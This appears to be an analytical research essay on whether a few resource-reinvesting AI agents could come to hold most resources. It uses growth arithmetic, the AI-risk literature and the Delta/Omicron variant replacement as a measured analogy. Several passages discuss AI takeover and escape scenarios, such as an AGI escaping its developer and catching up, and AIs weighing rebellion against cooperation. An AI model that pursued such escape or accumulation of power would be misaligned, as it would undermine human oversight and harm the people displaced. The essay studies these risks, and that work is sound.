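# Can a few expansionist AI agents outgrow a mostly bounded population?

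## The argument and its assumptions

AI agents are software systems that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. Much of the concern about them is that money, computing power and influence help with almost any goal, so capable agents may try to gather as much of these as they can. One reply is that an agent with a limited goal has little reason to do so, and that a population of mostly such agents is therefore fairly safe. Compound growth weakens the second claim, because even one agent that keeps reinvesting everything it earns may eventually hold most of the resources, however limited the other agents' goals are.

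Take a hundred agents that each start with one unit of resources, say a million dollars in money and hardware. Ninety-nine want a fixed amount. One of them runs a warehouse, another maintains a scientific archive, and once each has what its job takes, more money makes no difference to it. The hundredth always wants more. It sells its services, buys hardware with the proceeds and sells more services, all of it legally. If the ninety-nine stay where they are, the hundredth passes their combined holdings with its seventh doubling, at 128 units to 99. Three doublings later it has about 91 per cent of everything. (One in a hundred is a round number here, not an estimate.)

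### Why limited goals look safe

The worry about power is known as instrumental convergence, the idea that some things are useful for so many final goals that a capable agent will probably pursue them whatever it ultimately wants. Staying in operation is the usual example, and gaining resources is another. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, makes the idea precise by imagining that an agent's goals are drawn at random, with no outcome favoured in advance, and asking whether the agent would more likely than not pursue the thing in question. He finds that it would pursue power, on several definitions of power. But this result often fails to predict what an agent will do, because many pairs of options can't be ranked by power without knowing something about the agent's goals. It predicts better for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute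 power, which an agent with one per cent of the resources presumably lacks at the outset. Two other philosophers, Gallow and Thorstad, had each earlier found too little support for the claim that agents seek power by default.

That dispute is about most goals, and everyone can agree that some are exceptions. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, points out that an agent may be easy to satiate or may care only about the near future. She notes that someone who mainly wants to win the timed chess game in front of them shouldn't spend the time building a fortune to invest in better chess. She also doubts that developers have much economic reason to train very long-term goals into AI systems, since people heavily discount the future in their own decisions. So she can picture a world full of clever agents that are busy with near-term matters and have no incentive to pursue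 large schemes.

More recent work treats limited appetites as a design goal. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, recommends training AI systems so that each extra dollar is worth less to them than the last. Its running example is an AI whose utility from a wealth of w dollars is 1 − e^(−0.01w), which rises steeply at first and then flattens out just below 1. Suppose the AI could rebel with a 50 per cent chance of winning the universe, or cooperate and believe with 51 per cent confidence that humans will pay it what they promised. It will cooperate if 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) is greater than 0.50, where x is the promised sum in dollars, and that takes only about $394. If the sum is spread out over time and the AI discounts future payments at 10 per cent a year, this is a wage of roughly 10 cents a day. An AI whose utility rose in proportion to its resources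 would want more than half the universe in return for cooperating.

Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* describes a similar case. Some unintended preferences, such as a wish for a high score from an automated grader, take developers very few resources to satisfy. The post compares them to hunger, since hungry people often steal to eat but mostly have no need to once they are fed. If all of an AI's unintended preferences are of this kind and developers reliably satisfy 99 per cent of each, the AI should attempt a takeover only when it is about as confident of succeeding as it is that the developers will keep their word.

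These are reasonable arguments about a single agent deciding whether to rebel, but they don't cover agents like the hundredth one in the example, which never rebels. Both sources acknowledge this exception. *Risk-Averse AIs* grants that training may well produce "ambitious" AIs anyway, which assign high utility to large quantities of resources. Redwood Research warns that if an AI is 90 per cent easily satisfied and 10 per cent ambitious, satisfying the 90 per cent leaves its behaviour largely driven by ambition, apart from a lingering fear of getting caught. The post also says satiation has an advantage over legal autonomy for AIs because it gives ambitious AIs no right to outcompete humans in the economy, whereas the population argument considers what happens if some agent does get to compete.

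### Bounded and expansionist agents

A bounded agent has goals that need only limited resources or that extend only to a certain date. An expansionist agent can always use more resources and reinvests its gains to get them.

An agent can be expansionist without being malicious or valuing growth for its own sake. One instructed only to raise a company's revenue could qualify, and so could one that wants to fund as much medical research as possible. The agent must also act on its desire for more resources. An agent that would like a galaxy's resources but spends all its income every month isn't expansionist in this sense.

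A small-sounding goal is weak evidence that an agent is bounded. Grace describes a spectrum from an ordinary thermostat to a system so intent on keeping one room at 68 degrees that it buys research, influences the owner's culture and builds a mining empire. The target stays the same across the spectrum, but the systems search harder for further ways to hit it. An agent that wants a small thing with ever greater certainty can keep finding uses for money. Grace expects many real systems to stop well short of this because they won't be maximisers. For example, an AI that makes a supermarket chain profitable might just behave like someone doing that job.

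The $394 agent is a borderline case. At $394, it already has about 98 per cent of the utility that any fortune could give it, and it will turn down almost any gamble for the rest. But it would still rather have $395, and nothing in the formula stops a patient agent of this type from reinvesting for as long as doing so is safe and requires no sacrifice it cares about. Risk aversion limits gambling, but it makes an agent bounded only if something else, such as impatience or a cost of managing more wealth, keeps it from saving.

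Bounded agents come in at least three kinds, which behave differently once somebody else starts to grow:

- A satiated agent keeps a fixed stock and wants no more. The warehouse agent is one, if it uses whatever its stock yields for upkeep or hands it over to its owner. As the economy expands its share of the total falls, but the stock itself can stay intact.
- An impatient agent could use more, but it spends most of what it earns. Suppose it makes 10 per cent a year on its holdings and spends eight-tenths of that. It still grows at 2 per cent, while an expansionist agent with the same return grows at 10. So it is a competitor, only a slow one.
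- A short-horizon agent stops when its task ends. Until then it may gather resources quite aggressively, if they help with the task. Afterwards somebody else gets what is left: the owner, a successor agent, or whoever buys the hardware. If the buyer is the expansionist agent, a high turnover of short-horizon agents could even speed its growth.

They also differ in how much reason they have to care. A satiated agent that intends to keep its stock permanently has something to lose if a much larger neighbour turns hostile in thirty years. An impatient agent discounts that prospect heavily. A short-horizon agent with ten days left on its task has no stake in it unless its owner does and instructs it accordingly.

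### The premises

Set out in full, the argument runs:

1. A few agents reinvest more of what they earn than the rest do.
2. So they grow faster than the rest, and the gap in growth lasts.
3. There is room for growth: no physical or legal limit stops them first.
4. Nobody responds in time, whether by saving more, by refusing to trade or by restricting the growth.
5. So the fast growers' share of all resources approaches one.
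6. That share gives them control over the others, or harms the others in some other way.

Premise 1 is probably the easiest to grant. The usual case for AI risk has to show that most goals, or the goals that training tends to produce, lead to power-seeking, but this argument needs only one expansionist agent. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from effective malign agents*, a summary of the standard case for existential risk, makes the related point that controlling one AI's goals wouldn't amount to controlling a population's. Different parties can build systems with different goals, and differences in success then shape which systems prevail. It would also be hard to check that a population contains no expansionist agent. The Redwood post describes trying an early version of a preference test on Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model. The model reluctantly picked a charity donation in one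 sample and refused to pick anything in the other. It may have no such preferences, or it may not admit to them, and two samples can't settle which.

Premise 2 implicitly assumes that an agent can own assets, or at least control them, for long enough to grow by reinvesting. Grace expects that people will own most AI systems and collect the proceeds of their work, in which case the agent accumulates little or nothing for itself. The unit that grows may then be an owner together with an agent, and the owner's saving and spending habits may matter as much as the agent's goals.

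Step 5 is mostly arithmetic given the earlier premises, but "approaches" doesn't specify how long the process takes. Even a tiny gap in growth rates is enough eventually, though it takes a very long time, and any of premises 2 to 4 might stop holding before then. If room for growth runs out early, the expansionists' share may stay at whatever level it had reached.

Premise 4 looks weak at first, since the ninety-nine hold 99 per cent of the resources on the first day, and any humans and governments around them have resources of their own. They don't have to match the expansionist agent's growth if they can tax it or cut it off. But they might not bother, for the reasons of patience and horizon given above.

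Premise 6 is a separate claim that compounding does not establish. A satiated agent cares about its absolute budget rather than its place in the distribution, so it may be content with a millionth of a very large economy as long as nobody tries to take its stock.

### Who has made versions of it

The central idea is older than current AI agents. In *Why might the future be good?* (2013), the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that selection favours patience, so those who care most about the distant future will come to hold most of the influence over it. He was optimistic about this because he expected long-run preferences to be largely altruistic. In a public talk in July 2025, Joe Carlsmith worried about "locust-like" value systems that want only to grow and consume as fast as possible, and he concluded that the best futures would probably require considerable restraint on competition.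 In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel apply the idea to wealth. They argue that after full automation the most persistent savers will end up owning nearly everything, and they recommend a steeply progressive tax on capital, coordinated worldwide.

Nearly the same mechanism has therefore led to a hopeful forecast, a case for limits on competition and a tax proposal, partly because the arguments have different subjects. Christiano writes about people and organisations as well as machines, Carlsmith about the values that direct AI labour, and Trammell and Patel about investors and their heirs. An investor already has property rights and a bank account, and an AI agent may have neither, so conclusions about investors don't automatically apply to AI agents. *Should we expect the future to be good* also challenges Christiano's optimism.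 It breaks his case into three premises and a conclusion, and finds that too many unknown factors interact for anyone to put a principled probability on a good future.

AI Impacts argues that the standard argument for AI risk seems to apply equally well to corporations. The same objection arises here, since firms and families have been reinvesting at unequal rates for centuries and none of them owns the world. Trammell and Patel point to heirs who squander fortunes and young firms that take market share from established ones. They also think that, for most of history, capital has lost value as it accumulated faster than the labour needed to use it. An AI agent doesn't need heirs and might supply its own labour, but it would still face taxes and competitors.

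## How a constant growth gap turns a small share into a large one

The time expansionists need to reach a given share depends on their starting share and the gap between their growth rate and everyone else's. For now, this section assumes that the gap stays constant, that there is unlimited room to grow, and that nobody responds to the expansion.

### Deriving the rule

Call the expansionists' holdings E and everyone else's R. If E grows at a continuously compounded rate a, and R at a rate b, then after t years

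E(t) = E(0) × e^(at) and R(t) = R(0) × e^(bt).

Dividing E by R gives the odds:

odds(t) = odds(0) × e^((a − b)t).

The difference a − b is the growth gap, and it is all that remains of the two rates after the division. Expansionists growing at 12 per cent a year while the rest grow at 7 therefore gain ground exactly as fast as expansionists growing at 5 per cent while the rest don't grow at all. They would gain it just as fast in a shrinking economy if they lost 1 per cent a year and the rest lost 6.

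To turn odds back into a share, divide them by one plus themselves: share = odds / (1 + odds). The expansionists hold half of everything when the odds equal 1. Setting odds(t) to 1 and taking logarithms gives

time to half = ln((1 − starting share) / starting share) / gap.

For a starting share of 1 per cent, the fraction inside the logarithm is 99, and ln 99 is about 4.6. With a gap of 5 points, or 0.05, the wait is 4.6 / 0.05, or about 92 years. Other combinations, in years to half:

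| Starting share | Gap of 1 point a year | Gap of 5 points | Gap of 50 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 460 | 92 | 9 |
| 0.1% | 691 | 138 | 14 |
| One in a million | 1,382 | 276 | 28 |

Counting doublings of the odds is often easier. A 5-point gap doubles them about every 14 years, and a 50-point gap about every 17 months. Growing from a 1 per cent share to half takes 6.6 doublings, which is why the hundredth agent in the opening example needed seven. Starting from one in a million takes 20.

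The expansionists' share follows an S-shaped, or logistic, curve, rising at any moment by gap × share × (1 − share) a year. With a 5-point gap and a 1 per cent share, it rises by about a twentieth of a percentage point in the first year. When the share reaches 50 per cent, the same gap adds 1.25 points a year, 25 times as much, although neither side's growth rate has changed. Little therefore seems to change for decades. The share takes 92 years to grow from 1 per cent to 50 per cent, but it is only 9 per cent after 46 years and 24 per cent after 69.

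The curve is symmetrical. The odds are 1 to 99 at 1 per cent and 99 to 1 at 99 per cent, so getting from half to 99 per cent takes as long as getting from 1 per cent to half, another 92 years in this case. The others' share then keeps shrinking but never reaches zero.

### A tiny start costs less than a narrow gap

The time expansionists take to reach half of all resources depends on their starting share only through its logarithm. Cutting that share ten-thousandfold, from 1 per cent to one in a million, triples the wait. At a 5-point growth gap, each tenfold cut adds about 46 years. The wait is inversely proportional to the gap, so halving the gap doubles the wait whatever the starting share. An agent with a millionth of all resources and a gap of 15 points reaches half in 92 years, the same as an agent with 1 per cent and a gap of 5 points.

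The small size of an expansionist minority is therefore only weakly reassuring. Any forecast of the wait is also fragile, because raising the growth gap from 1 point to 5 points shortens it from 460 years to 92. With no gap, the minority's share doesn't grow.

If the gap changes over time, the formula uses its running total instead of gap × time. A 10-point gap lasting five years has the same effect as a 5-point gap lasting ten. A 5-point gap that closes after twenty years raises a 1 per cent share to about 2.7 per cent, where it stays.

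The gap can also change when no agent changes its behaviour, because the rest of the population is a mixture. Suppose half of the non-expansionists' wealth belongs to satiated agents that don't grow, half belongs to impatient agents growing at 2 per cent, and the expansionists grow at 10 per cent. The gap starts at 9 percentage points and falls towards 8 as the impatient agents come to hold more of the non-expansionists' wealth. If several expansionists grow at the same rate, their combined share of all wealth approaches 100 per cent, but each keeps its original fraction of the group's holdings, so none of them need ever hold a majority by itself.

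### The rogue hedge-fund employee

In *Rogue AGI Embodies Valuable Intellectual Property*, Xu and Shulman (2021) consider whether an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do most of the work people do, could escape from the company that built it and eventually catch up with that company. They compare the AGI to an employee who leaves a trillion-dollar hedge fund with $100 million, a ten-thousandth of the fund's capital. Unethical business practices give the employee a "2x higher yearly growth rate" than the fund, and Xu and Shulman estimate that the employee would catch up in 13 years.

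Thirteen years is about right if the ratio of the employee's capital to the fund's doubles every year, since 13.3 doublings make a factor of 10,000. But that takes remarkable returns. If the fund earns 5 per cent a year, the employee's capital has to grow by a factor of 2 × 1.05 = 2.10 each year, which means earning 110 per cent a year for more than a decade. The gap between the two continuously compounded growth rates is 69 percentage points.

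A more natural reading of "2x" is a return of 10 per cent against 5. Hoagy, a commenter on Xu and Shulman's post, takes it that way and calculates

ln(10,000) / ln(1.05) = 189 years.

The top of this fraction is correct. The bottom should be the logarithm of the factor by which the *ratio* of the two fortunes grows each year, and that factor is 1.10 / 1.05, or about 1.048. The exact figure is therefore

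ln(10,000) / ln(1.10 / 1.05) = 198 years.

Using 1.05 on its own treats the employee as earning 5 per cent while the fund earns nothing. Continuously compounded rates can be subtracted (10 and 5 per cent would give 184 years), but with annual returns one growth factor has to be divided by the other. Subtracting annual returns makes the answer only nine years too short here, but with returns of 100 and 50 per cent it would give 23 years instead of 32.

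The two readings of the phrase about growth therefore give 13 years and 198 years. Changing the starting amount has a much smaller effect. Xu and Shulman suggest that the employee's knowledge of the fund's strategies may be worth closer to 10 per cent of the fund than 0.01 per cent, but starting with a thousand times as much only shortens the 198 years to about 50.

Hoagy also distinguishes growth in the capital an investor already has from new capital that other people hand over. BlackRock's managed assets grew partly in the second way, and with that kind of growth it is easy to imagine swings much faster than a yearly doubling. Another commenter, Donald Hobson, rejects the set-up altogether, arguing that it wrongly assumes that an agent can gain resources only slowly, by reinvesting, and that a rich agent can withstand sabotage by a much poorer one. Theft does move the odds in a single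 step, both by adding to E and by taking from R. But it would be a faster route than the one examined here, and the hundredth agent was interesting because it broke no laws.

### The company with a trillion dollars of machines

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) is mostly about countries, but an appendix applies the same arithmetic to one company. The company has acquired $1 trillion of physical capital and has a monopoly on the most advanced AI for nine months, until a rival catches up. Everyone else has about $400 trillion of physical capital, estimated by multiplying world output of roughly $100 trillion a year by a capital-to-output ratio of 4. To overtake everyone else, the company needs nine doublings, since eight would take it to $256 trillion and nine to $512 trillion. Its machines must therefore build copies of themselves fast enough to double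 its capital every month. Its share of the world's physical capital would then have grown from a quarter of 1 per cent to 56 per cent.

The post's author thinks such fast growth is unlikely straight after AGI and expects a doubling time of about a year. At that pace, the company would need 8.6 years to catch up, and its monopoly would have ended long before then. *The industrial explosion* tentatively estimates that the number of robots could also double in on the order of a year, given today's physical technology and abundant AI labour. It adds that the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. At that rate, the company would need 52 years to catch up. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) uses data on US industry to argue that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year.

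These figures are all growth rates, but the rule requires a difference between growth rates. The company's nine-month calculation assumes that everyone else stays at $400 trillion, which introduces little error over nine months but a large one over nine years. If other firms can build or buy the same machines, their capital also doubles every year, so the gap is zero and the company's share stays at a quarter of 1 per cent however large the economy becomes. Binder's estimate is for a whole economy, so we can't infer from it alone whether one owner would outgrow another.

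A note added to Forethought's post makes the scenario somewhat more likely. The author now thinks the nine months should start later, after a burst of AI systems improving AI software has ended, when the company would have far better AI to design its machines. In the LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, one reader calculated that capital could start by doubling every 2.4 months and still meet the deadline, provided that the pace of growth itself doubled with every three doublings of capital. The author replied with a more modest scenario, in which the company has a six-month lead and $250 billion of physical capital, which doubles about once a month at first and then faster. That scenario depends nearly entirely on the acceleration, because six steady monthly doublings would turn $250 billion into $16 trillion, only 4 per cent of what the rest of the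 world holds. The author still thinks the company would probably fail.

The rest of the world has 400 million times as much capital as an AI agent with $1 million, like those in the opening example, and 400 times as much as the company. If its capital doubles every year and everyone else's stays constant, the agent needs 29 years to catch up, while the company needs just under nine. Starting with a millionth of the company's capital therefore delays the agent by about twenty years. It is much harder to work out whether such an agent could double its capital even once in a year while others could not.

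### A measured case: two variants of a virus

Virus variants test the rule better than made-up companies do, because variants compete for the same hosts and laboratories count them every day. Epidemiologists already use the same formula. Blanquart, Hozé and colleagues (2022) write in *Selection for infectivity profiles in slow and fast epidemics* that the logarithm of a new variant's odds rises in a straight line whose slope is the difference between the two growth rates. According to *The Canadian VirusSeq Data Portal and Duotang*, an advantage of 0.1 a day takes a variant from 10 per cent of cases to 90 per cent in 44 days.

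In the spring of 2021, the Delta variant of the COVID-19 virus displaced the Alpha variant in England. Piantham and Ito (2022), in *Predicting the Trajectory of Replacements of SARS-CoV-2 Variants Using Relative Reproduction Numbers*, reconstructed the change from 399,350 genetic sequences of the two variants. They estimated that a person with Delta infected, on average, 1.88 times as many people as a person with Alpha (95 per cent confidence interval 1.85 to 1.91). Delta made up about 0.05 per cent of cases on 18 March, then passed 5 per cent on 21 April, half on 14 May and 95 per cent on 7 June.

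Delta therefore took 23 days to go from 5 per cent to half and almost the same time, 24 days, to go from half to 95 per cent. Those dates imply a growth gap of about 12.5 per cent a day, with the odds doubling every five and a half days. Lythgoe, Golubchik and colleagues (2023), in *Lineage replacement and evolution*, found a slightly lower figure using the UK's random household survey, which also caught infections without symptoms. In that survey, Delta's advantage over all other variants in circulation peaked at around 10 per cent a day.

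The symmetry is weaker evidence than it looks, because the dates come from a fitted curve, and the model behind the curve assumes a constant advantage. The predictions are a better test. Piantham and Ito repeated the estimate nineteen times, each time with only the data available up to a certain date. When Delta had 5 per cent of cases, the data put its advantage at 2.15, which was too high. From 15 per cent onwards the estimates stayed between 1.84 and 1.97, and predictions of the day on which Delta would reach 90 per cent were never more than three days out. So by 30 April, with Delta at 15 per cent, the data would have been enough to forecast most of the replacement. (Laboratories took another ten to sixteen days to submit most sequences, so a forecaster at the time would have been a little later.)

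To explain why the gap held so steady, Blanquart and colleagues point to the short period, in which the conditions of the epidemic varied little. They also estimate that Delta and Alpha had similar generation times, meaning similar delays between one infection and the infections it causes. A variant with a shorter generation time gains more when an epidemic is growing fast and less when it is growing slowly, so the gap between two variants with different generation times would widen and narrow with the state of the epidemic. When generation times are similar, a change in how much people mix speeds up or slows down both variants and leaves most of the difference intact. Another group, however, put Delta's generation time at 4.7 days and Alpha's at 5.5.

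Conditions also changed while Delta spread. England relaxed its lockdown on 17 May, and the share of people with two vaccine doses rose from 7 per cent to 39 per cent between 1 April and 1 June. Delta's share dipped briefly in late May, for reasons Piantham and Ito couldn't identify, then rose again. Alpha's rise a few months earlier had been less regular. Blanquart and colleagues note that estimates of its transmission advantage in the UK fell from 89 per cent in December to 54 per cent by mid-January.

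The growth gap also varied by country. Earlier studies cited by Piantham and Ito estimated Delta's advantage over Alpha at 1.35 in Japan and 2.17 in Denmark. If the time between successive infections were the same everywhere, the Japanese figure would mean a growth gap about half of England's, and Delta would take roughly twice as long to go from a small share to a large one. An expansionist agent's growth gap may vary similarly between markets and legal systems, so a gap measured in one of them is a poor guide to the others.

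Fast early growth didn't always lead to dominance. *Replacement dynamics and the pathogenesis of the Alpha, Delta and Omicron variants* describes an offshoot of Delta, called Delta Plus, that at first grew exponentially, doubling in as little as three and a half days. It then levelled off, and after 172 days it made up about 14 per cent of sequenced cases. Its growth looked like that of a variant that coexists with its rivals, but a forecast that extended its early growth along an S-curve would have wrongly predicted that it would replace them.

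Delta was dominant until Omicron, a faster-growing variant, arrived. Paton, Overton and Ward (2022), in *The rapid replacement of the Delta variant by Omicron (B.1.1.529) in England*, tracked a marker in test results that distinguished the two variants. UK laboratories identified the first Omicron case on 27 November 2021, and by 1 January about 98 per cent of the tests in England carried the marker. Part of Omicron's advantage probably came from evading vaccines, because until mid-December it replaced Delta 16 per cent faster among people with at least two doses than among the unvaccinated.

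This time the gap between Omicron's and Delta's growth rates fell by about half around 14 December. It fell in every region of England at once, although Omicron already accounted for 78 per cent of cases in London and only 23 per cent in the North East. Paton and colleagues think this timing rules out competition between the variants as the cause. They suggest that people may have changed their behaviour, perhaps in response to public health messages, in a way that slowed Omicron more than Delta. By 20 December Omicron's share in the North East was about 21 per cent lower than it would have been if the gap had stayed constant. Omicron still grew faster than Delta, though, and eventually replaced it there too.

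Delta accounted for nearly all of England's infections that autumn, but that didn't protect it from a newcomer that started from almost nothing and grew faster. Lythgoe and colleagues found the same pattern across three years of the pandemic. Each variant that swept the country had an advantage over its predecessors and lost it when a fitter successor arrived. An expansionist agent with 99 per cent of all resources would be in a similar position if another agent found a way to grow faster, unless the first agent could use its resources to stop the second.

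## Reinvestment and how long a growth gap lasts

An expansionist agent outgrows the others because it reinvests more of its income in growth, and it has to keep doing so for decades to reach a majority. Delta outgrew Alpha because each infected person passed it on to more people, a built-in advantage that an expansionist agent may not have.

### Return, reinvestment and losses

An agent's growth breaks down into three parts:

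growth rate = return × reinvestment rate − losses.

The return is what the agent's resources yield in a year, after wear and tear. The reinvestment rate is the fraction of that yield the agent puts back into growth. Losses are anything else that reduces the agent's holdings, such as theft, fines and failed projects.

Suppose every agent has a return of 10 per cent and no losses. An expansionist agent that reinvests everything grows at 10 per cent a year, and the growth gap depends on what the rest do with the same return:

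| What the rest do | Their growth | Growth gap | Time to half from a 1% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinvest half | 5% | 5 points | 92 years |
| Reinvest a tenth | 1% | 9 points | 51 years |
| Reinvest nothing, being satiated | 0% | 10 points | 46 years |

Reinvesting half of its income therefore gives the majority only twice as much time as reinvesting nothing. The same difference in reinvestment rates also matters more when returns are higher, because the growth gap is the return multiplied by that difference. At a return of 50 per cent, agents that reinvest half their income grow 25 percentage points a year more slowly than agents that reinvest all of it, and the 92 years shrink to 18.

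If an agent spends a fixed fraction of its wealth, rather than of its income, the gap between its growth rate and that of an agent that spends nothing doesn't depend on the return. US foundations, for example, typically have to spend at least 5 per cent of their assets each year. Trammell and Patel think this minimum will mean very little in a fully automated economy, where returns will probably be many times higher, so a foundation could meet it and still grow very fast. But its growth rate would stay 5 percentage points below that of an agent that spends nothing. If such foundations began with 99 per cent of all resources and agents that spend nothing held the rest, the foundations would lose their majority in 92 years, whether the return was 10 per cent or 100 per cent.

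Losses change the gap only if they fall more heavily on one side. If fines and failed projects cost the expansionist 5 points a year more than they cost everyone else, it grows at 5 per cent and no longer gains on agents that reinvest half. An agent whose wealth is mostly computer hardware also has to cover heavy depreciation before it earns any return. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that graphics processors, the chips behind most current AI, depreciate at 30 per cent a year, compared with the old rule of thumb of 5 to 10 per cent for capital in general. An agent holding only such chips would have to earn 40 per cent a year on them to get a 10 per cent return.

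### A one-time advantage or a compounding one

An agent that cares more about the future than others do might gain a lead of fixed size, or one that keeps growing. Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, suggests that the lead may be a one-time gain. Suppose an AI that doesn't share human aims holds 1 per cent of all resources and devotes all of it to the long-term future, while humans hold the rest and devote a tenth of their share. If the gain happens only once, the AI ends up with roughly a tenth of the influence over the long term.

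That is right if the parties divide a prize only once. Say the prize is a newly opened tract of land, and each side gets a share in proportion to what it spends on claims. The AI spends its 1 unit and humans spend 9.9 of their 99, so the AI gets 1/10.9 of the land, or about 9 per cent. After that, the AI gains nothing more from its devotion to the future.

The result changes if both sides repeat these habits every year at a 10 per cent return. The AI reinvests everything and grows at 10 per cent, while humans spend nine-tenths of their income and grow at 1 per cent. With this 9-point gap, the AI has a majority in about 51 years. Its odds rise tenfold every 26 years, whereas in the land example they rise about tenfold and then stop.

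But the growth advantage doesn't always compound. Christiano proposes, as a simplification, to look only at the part of people's preferences that concerns the long term. To illustrate, suppose humans put a tenth of their wealth into a fund that reinvests everything, and live off the income from the rest. In the first year their total wealth rises by 1 per cent, just as it would if they saved a tenth of their income. But the fund grows as fast as the AI's wealth, so the AI never has more than 1 unit for every 9.9 in the fund. After 51 years the AI holds just under 9 per cent of all wealth instead of half.

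Which assumption applies depends on what people do with the income from their savings. The one-time assumption fits a prize that the parties divide once, or a population that locks its long-term savings away and lets them grow. The compounding assumption fits a population that keeps spending the same fraction of all its income, including the income from past savings. The impatient agents described earlier behave in this second way, and I'd guess most people do too, given how few set up a fund to lock their savings away.

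Wei Dai, a commenter on Christiano's essay, wasn't sure that the advantage comes only once. He added that even a one-time advantage could deprive humans of much of the future's potential value, if on reflection they would wish they had given the long term more weight. Christiano replied that he does worry about people neglecting the future, particularly that some would hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed a good idea at the time. That would raise the AI's share directly, on top of anything it gained by saving.

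### Why selection might favour patience

Christiano's 2013 essay on why the future might be good makes a more general argument about who gains influence over time. He thinks many people misunderstand what long-run competition selects for when they expect it to strip away kindness and leave only self-interest. Suppose one person wants a universe full of happy people and another wants a universe full of copies of herself. The first person would be foolish to start making people happy at once while the second expanded without limit. The first should gather resources as she does, or work with others to stop her, and use his share to make people happy later.

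On this view, anyone who cares about the future has reason to survive, accumulate resources and defend them, whatever their ultimate goals. Selection therefore depends little on whether those goals are selfish or altruistic. It favours those who are willing to wait, much as patient investors end up richer than impatient ones.

He recognises that history doesn't look like this and gives two reasons. Animals mostly don't plan backwards from distant goals, so evolution had to work through drives such as hunger. Humans also pass on their values unreliably. Children differ from their parents, and a foundation that grows by hiring staff gradually takes on the values of the people it can hire. Machines that could plan far ahead and control their successors' values would face neither obstacle.

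This argument applies only partly to a bounded population. It gives a satiated agent a reason to build reserves only while its stock is in danger. Christiano expects selection to weed out impatient agents, but his argument gives them no motive to prevent their decline. A short-horizon agent may accumulate resources eagerly, but only until its deadline.

The argument therefore gives little reason to expect bounded agents to keep up. Christiano's optimism depended on other patient actors with good values, who would grow as fast as the selfish ones. A population of one expansionist and ninety-nine bounded agents contains no such actors.

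### Replies to the patience argument

In *Long Legacies And Fights In A Competitive Universe*, the economist Robin Hanson asks why, if patience wins, the world isn't already full of patient savers. Returns on investment have long exceeded the growth rate of the economy, so a nation, religion or family with a long view could have bought future influence cheaply just by saving, yet few seem to have done so.

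Hanson considers three explanations. The first is genetic. A child carries half of each parent's genes, so parents may have evolved to discount benefits by about a factor of two per generation, which is between 2 and 3 per cent a year if generations last 25 to 30 years. The second is that people are bad at long plans and can't be trusted with large reserves. As evidence, he notes that about 8 per cent of world production goes into projects costing over a billion dollars each, which consistently finish late and over budget. He leans towards the third, that cultures learn slowly and have found ways to serve the long term only in a few areas, such as winning religious converts.

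Patient agents could still prevail eventually. In *Long Views Are Coming*, Hanson expects that competition, if it goes on long enough, will produce organisations that can plan far ahead, and that these will dominate. Christiano mostly agrees with him about this long-run outcome. But patient savers are scarce today, which is a reason to doubt that groups can easily keep up a high reinvestment rate, even when they would gain from it.

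In *Should we expect the future to be good*, Neil Crawford considers which patient group would win. He models groups that spread at different rates, starting with altruists who care about the far future and make up 1 per cent of the population. If they spread 10 per cent faster than everyone else, they eventually take over. Crawford writes that they would reach 5 per cent within seven years, but his equation gives about seventeen. He then adds fanatics, who care just as much about the future but want something the altruists would hate.

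In that version, the altruists spread at a rate of 1.5 and the fanatics at 1.8, while the rest of the population spreads at 1. The fanatics start with 0.2 per cent of the population, but make up about half of it by the time the altruists' share peaks at just over 20 per cent. So a fast-growing minority can outgrow the majority and still lose to one that starts smaller but grows faster. Crawford concedes that no single fanatical group is likely to keep such a lead permanently, but he finds it just as implausible that altruists would outpace every fanatical group.

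He also argues that altruists may be slower to act because they know how little they can foresee and are unsure which values they would endorse after more thought. They may avoid drastic steps that less thoughtful people would take. People with short-term aims can also shape the distant future without trying to. His example is Donald Trump's decision to withdraw the United States from the Paris climate agreement.

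This is a fair objection to Christiano's claim about influence, but it is weaker against the claim about resources. Reinvesting income isn't a drastic step, and a cautious altruist or a cautious expansionist agent can do it for decades while still deciding what to use the money for.

In a variant of the model in Crawford's appendix, a group that grows steadily overtakes rivals that grow faster only some of the time. Ten fanatical groups start with 9.5 per cent of the population each, and altruists have the other 5 per cent. At each step, one fanatical group spreads at a rate of 2 and the other nine at 0.8, while the altruists always spread at 1.5. The fanatical groups take turns at the higher rate, so each averages 0.92, and the altruists come to outnumber them even though one fanatical group is always growing faster than they are.

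### What happens when successors stop reinvesting

An expansionist agent that has to grow for half a century will rely on copies, successors and perhaps hired managers. Some of them may start to spend what they have or become content with it. Their resources then count toward the bounded share instead of the expansionist one.

Suppose a constant fraction of the expansionists' holdings leaks away like this every year. Without a leak, their share rises by gap × share × (1 − share) a year. The leak takes off leak × share. The two balance when

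share = 1 − leak / gap.

The expansionists' share therefore levels off below 100 per cent. With a gap of 10 points and a leak of 1 per cent a year, it settles at 90 per cent, and the time to reach half rises only from 46 years to 52. With a leak of 5 per cent, the share approaches half but never reaches it. If the leak is larger than the gap, the share shrinks from the start.

Human families would do badly by this measure. If fortunes pass to heirs every thirty years, and half of the money at each handover goes to heirs who live like everybody else, the leak is about 2.3 per cent a year. If the families that keep reinvesting have a growth gap of 5 points, their combined share can't rise above about 54 per cent. This calculation assumes that nobody moves the other way. The ceiling is higher if some bounded agents turn expansionist, or sell their assets to expansionists when their tasks end.

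### What happened to human fortunes

Human fortunes have had centuries to compound, so they are an obvious place to look for a lasting growth gap. Rich people do seem to accumulate wealth faster, but not always by saving a larger share of their income. *Saving Behavior Across the Wealth Distribution* (Fagereng, Holm and colleagues, 2021) compared households using Norwegian administrative records of income and wealth. The rich saved about the same fraction of their income as the poor, excluding capital gains (increases in the value of what people already own). With capital gains included, saving rates rose strongly with wealth.

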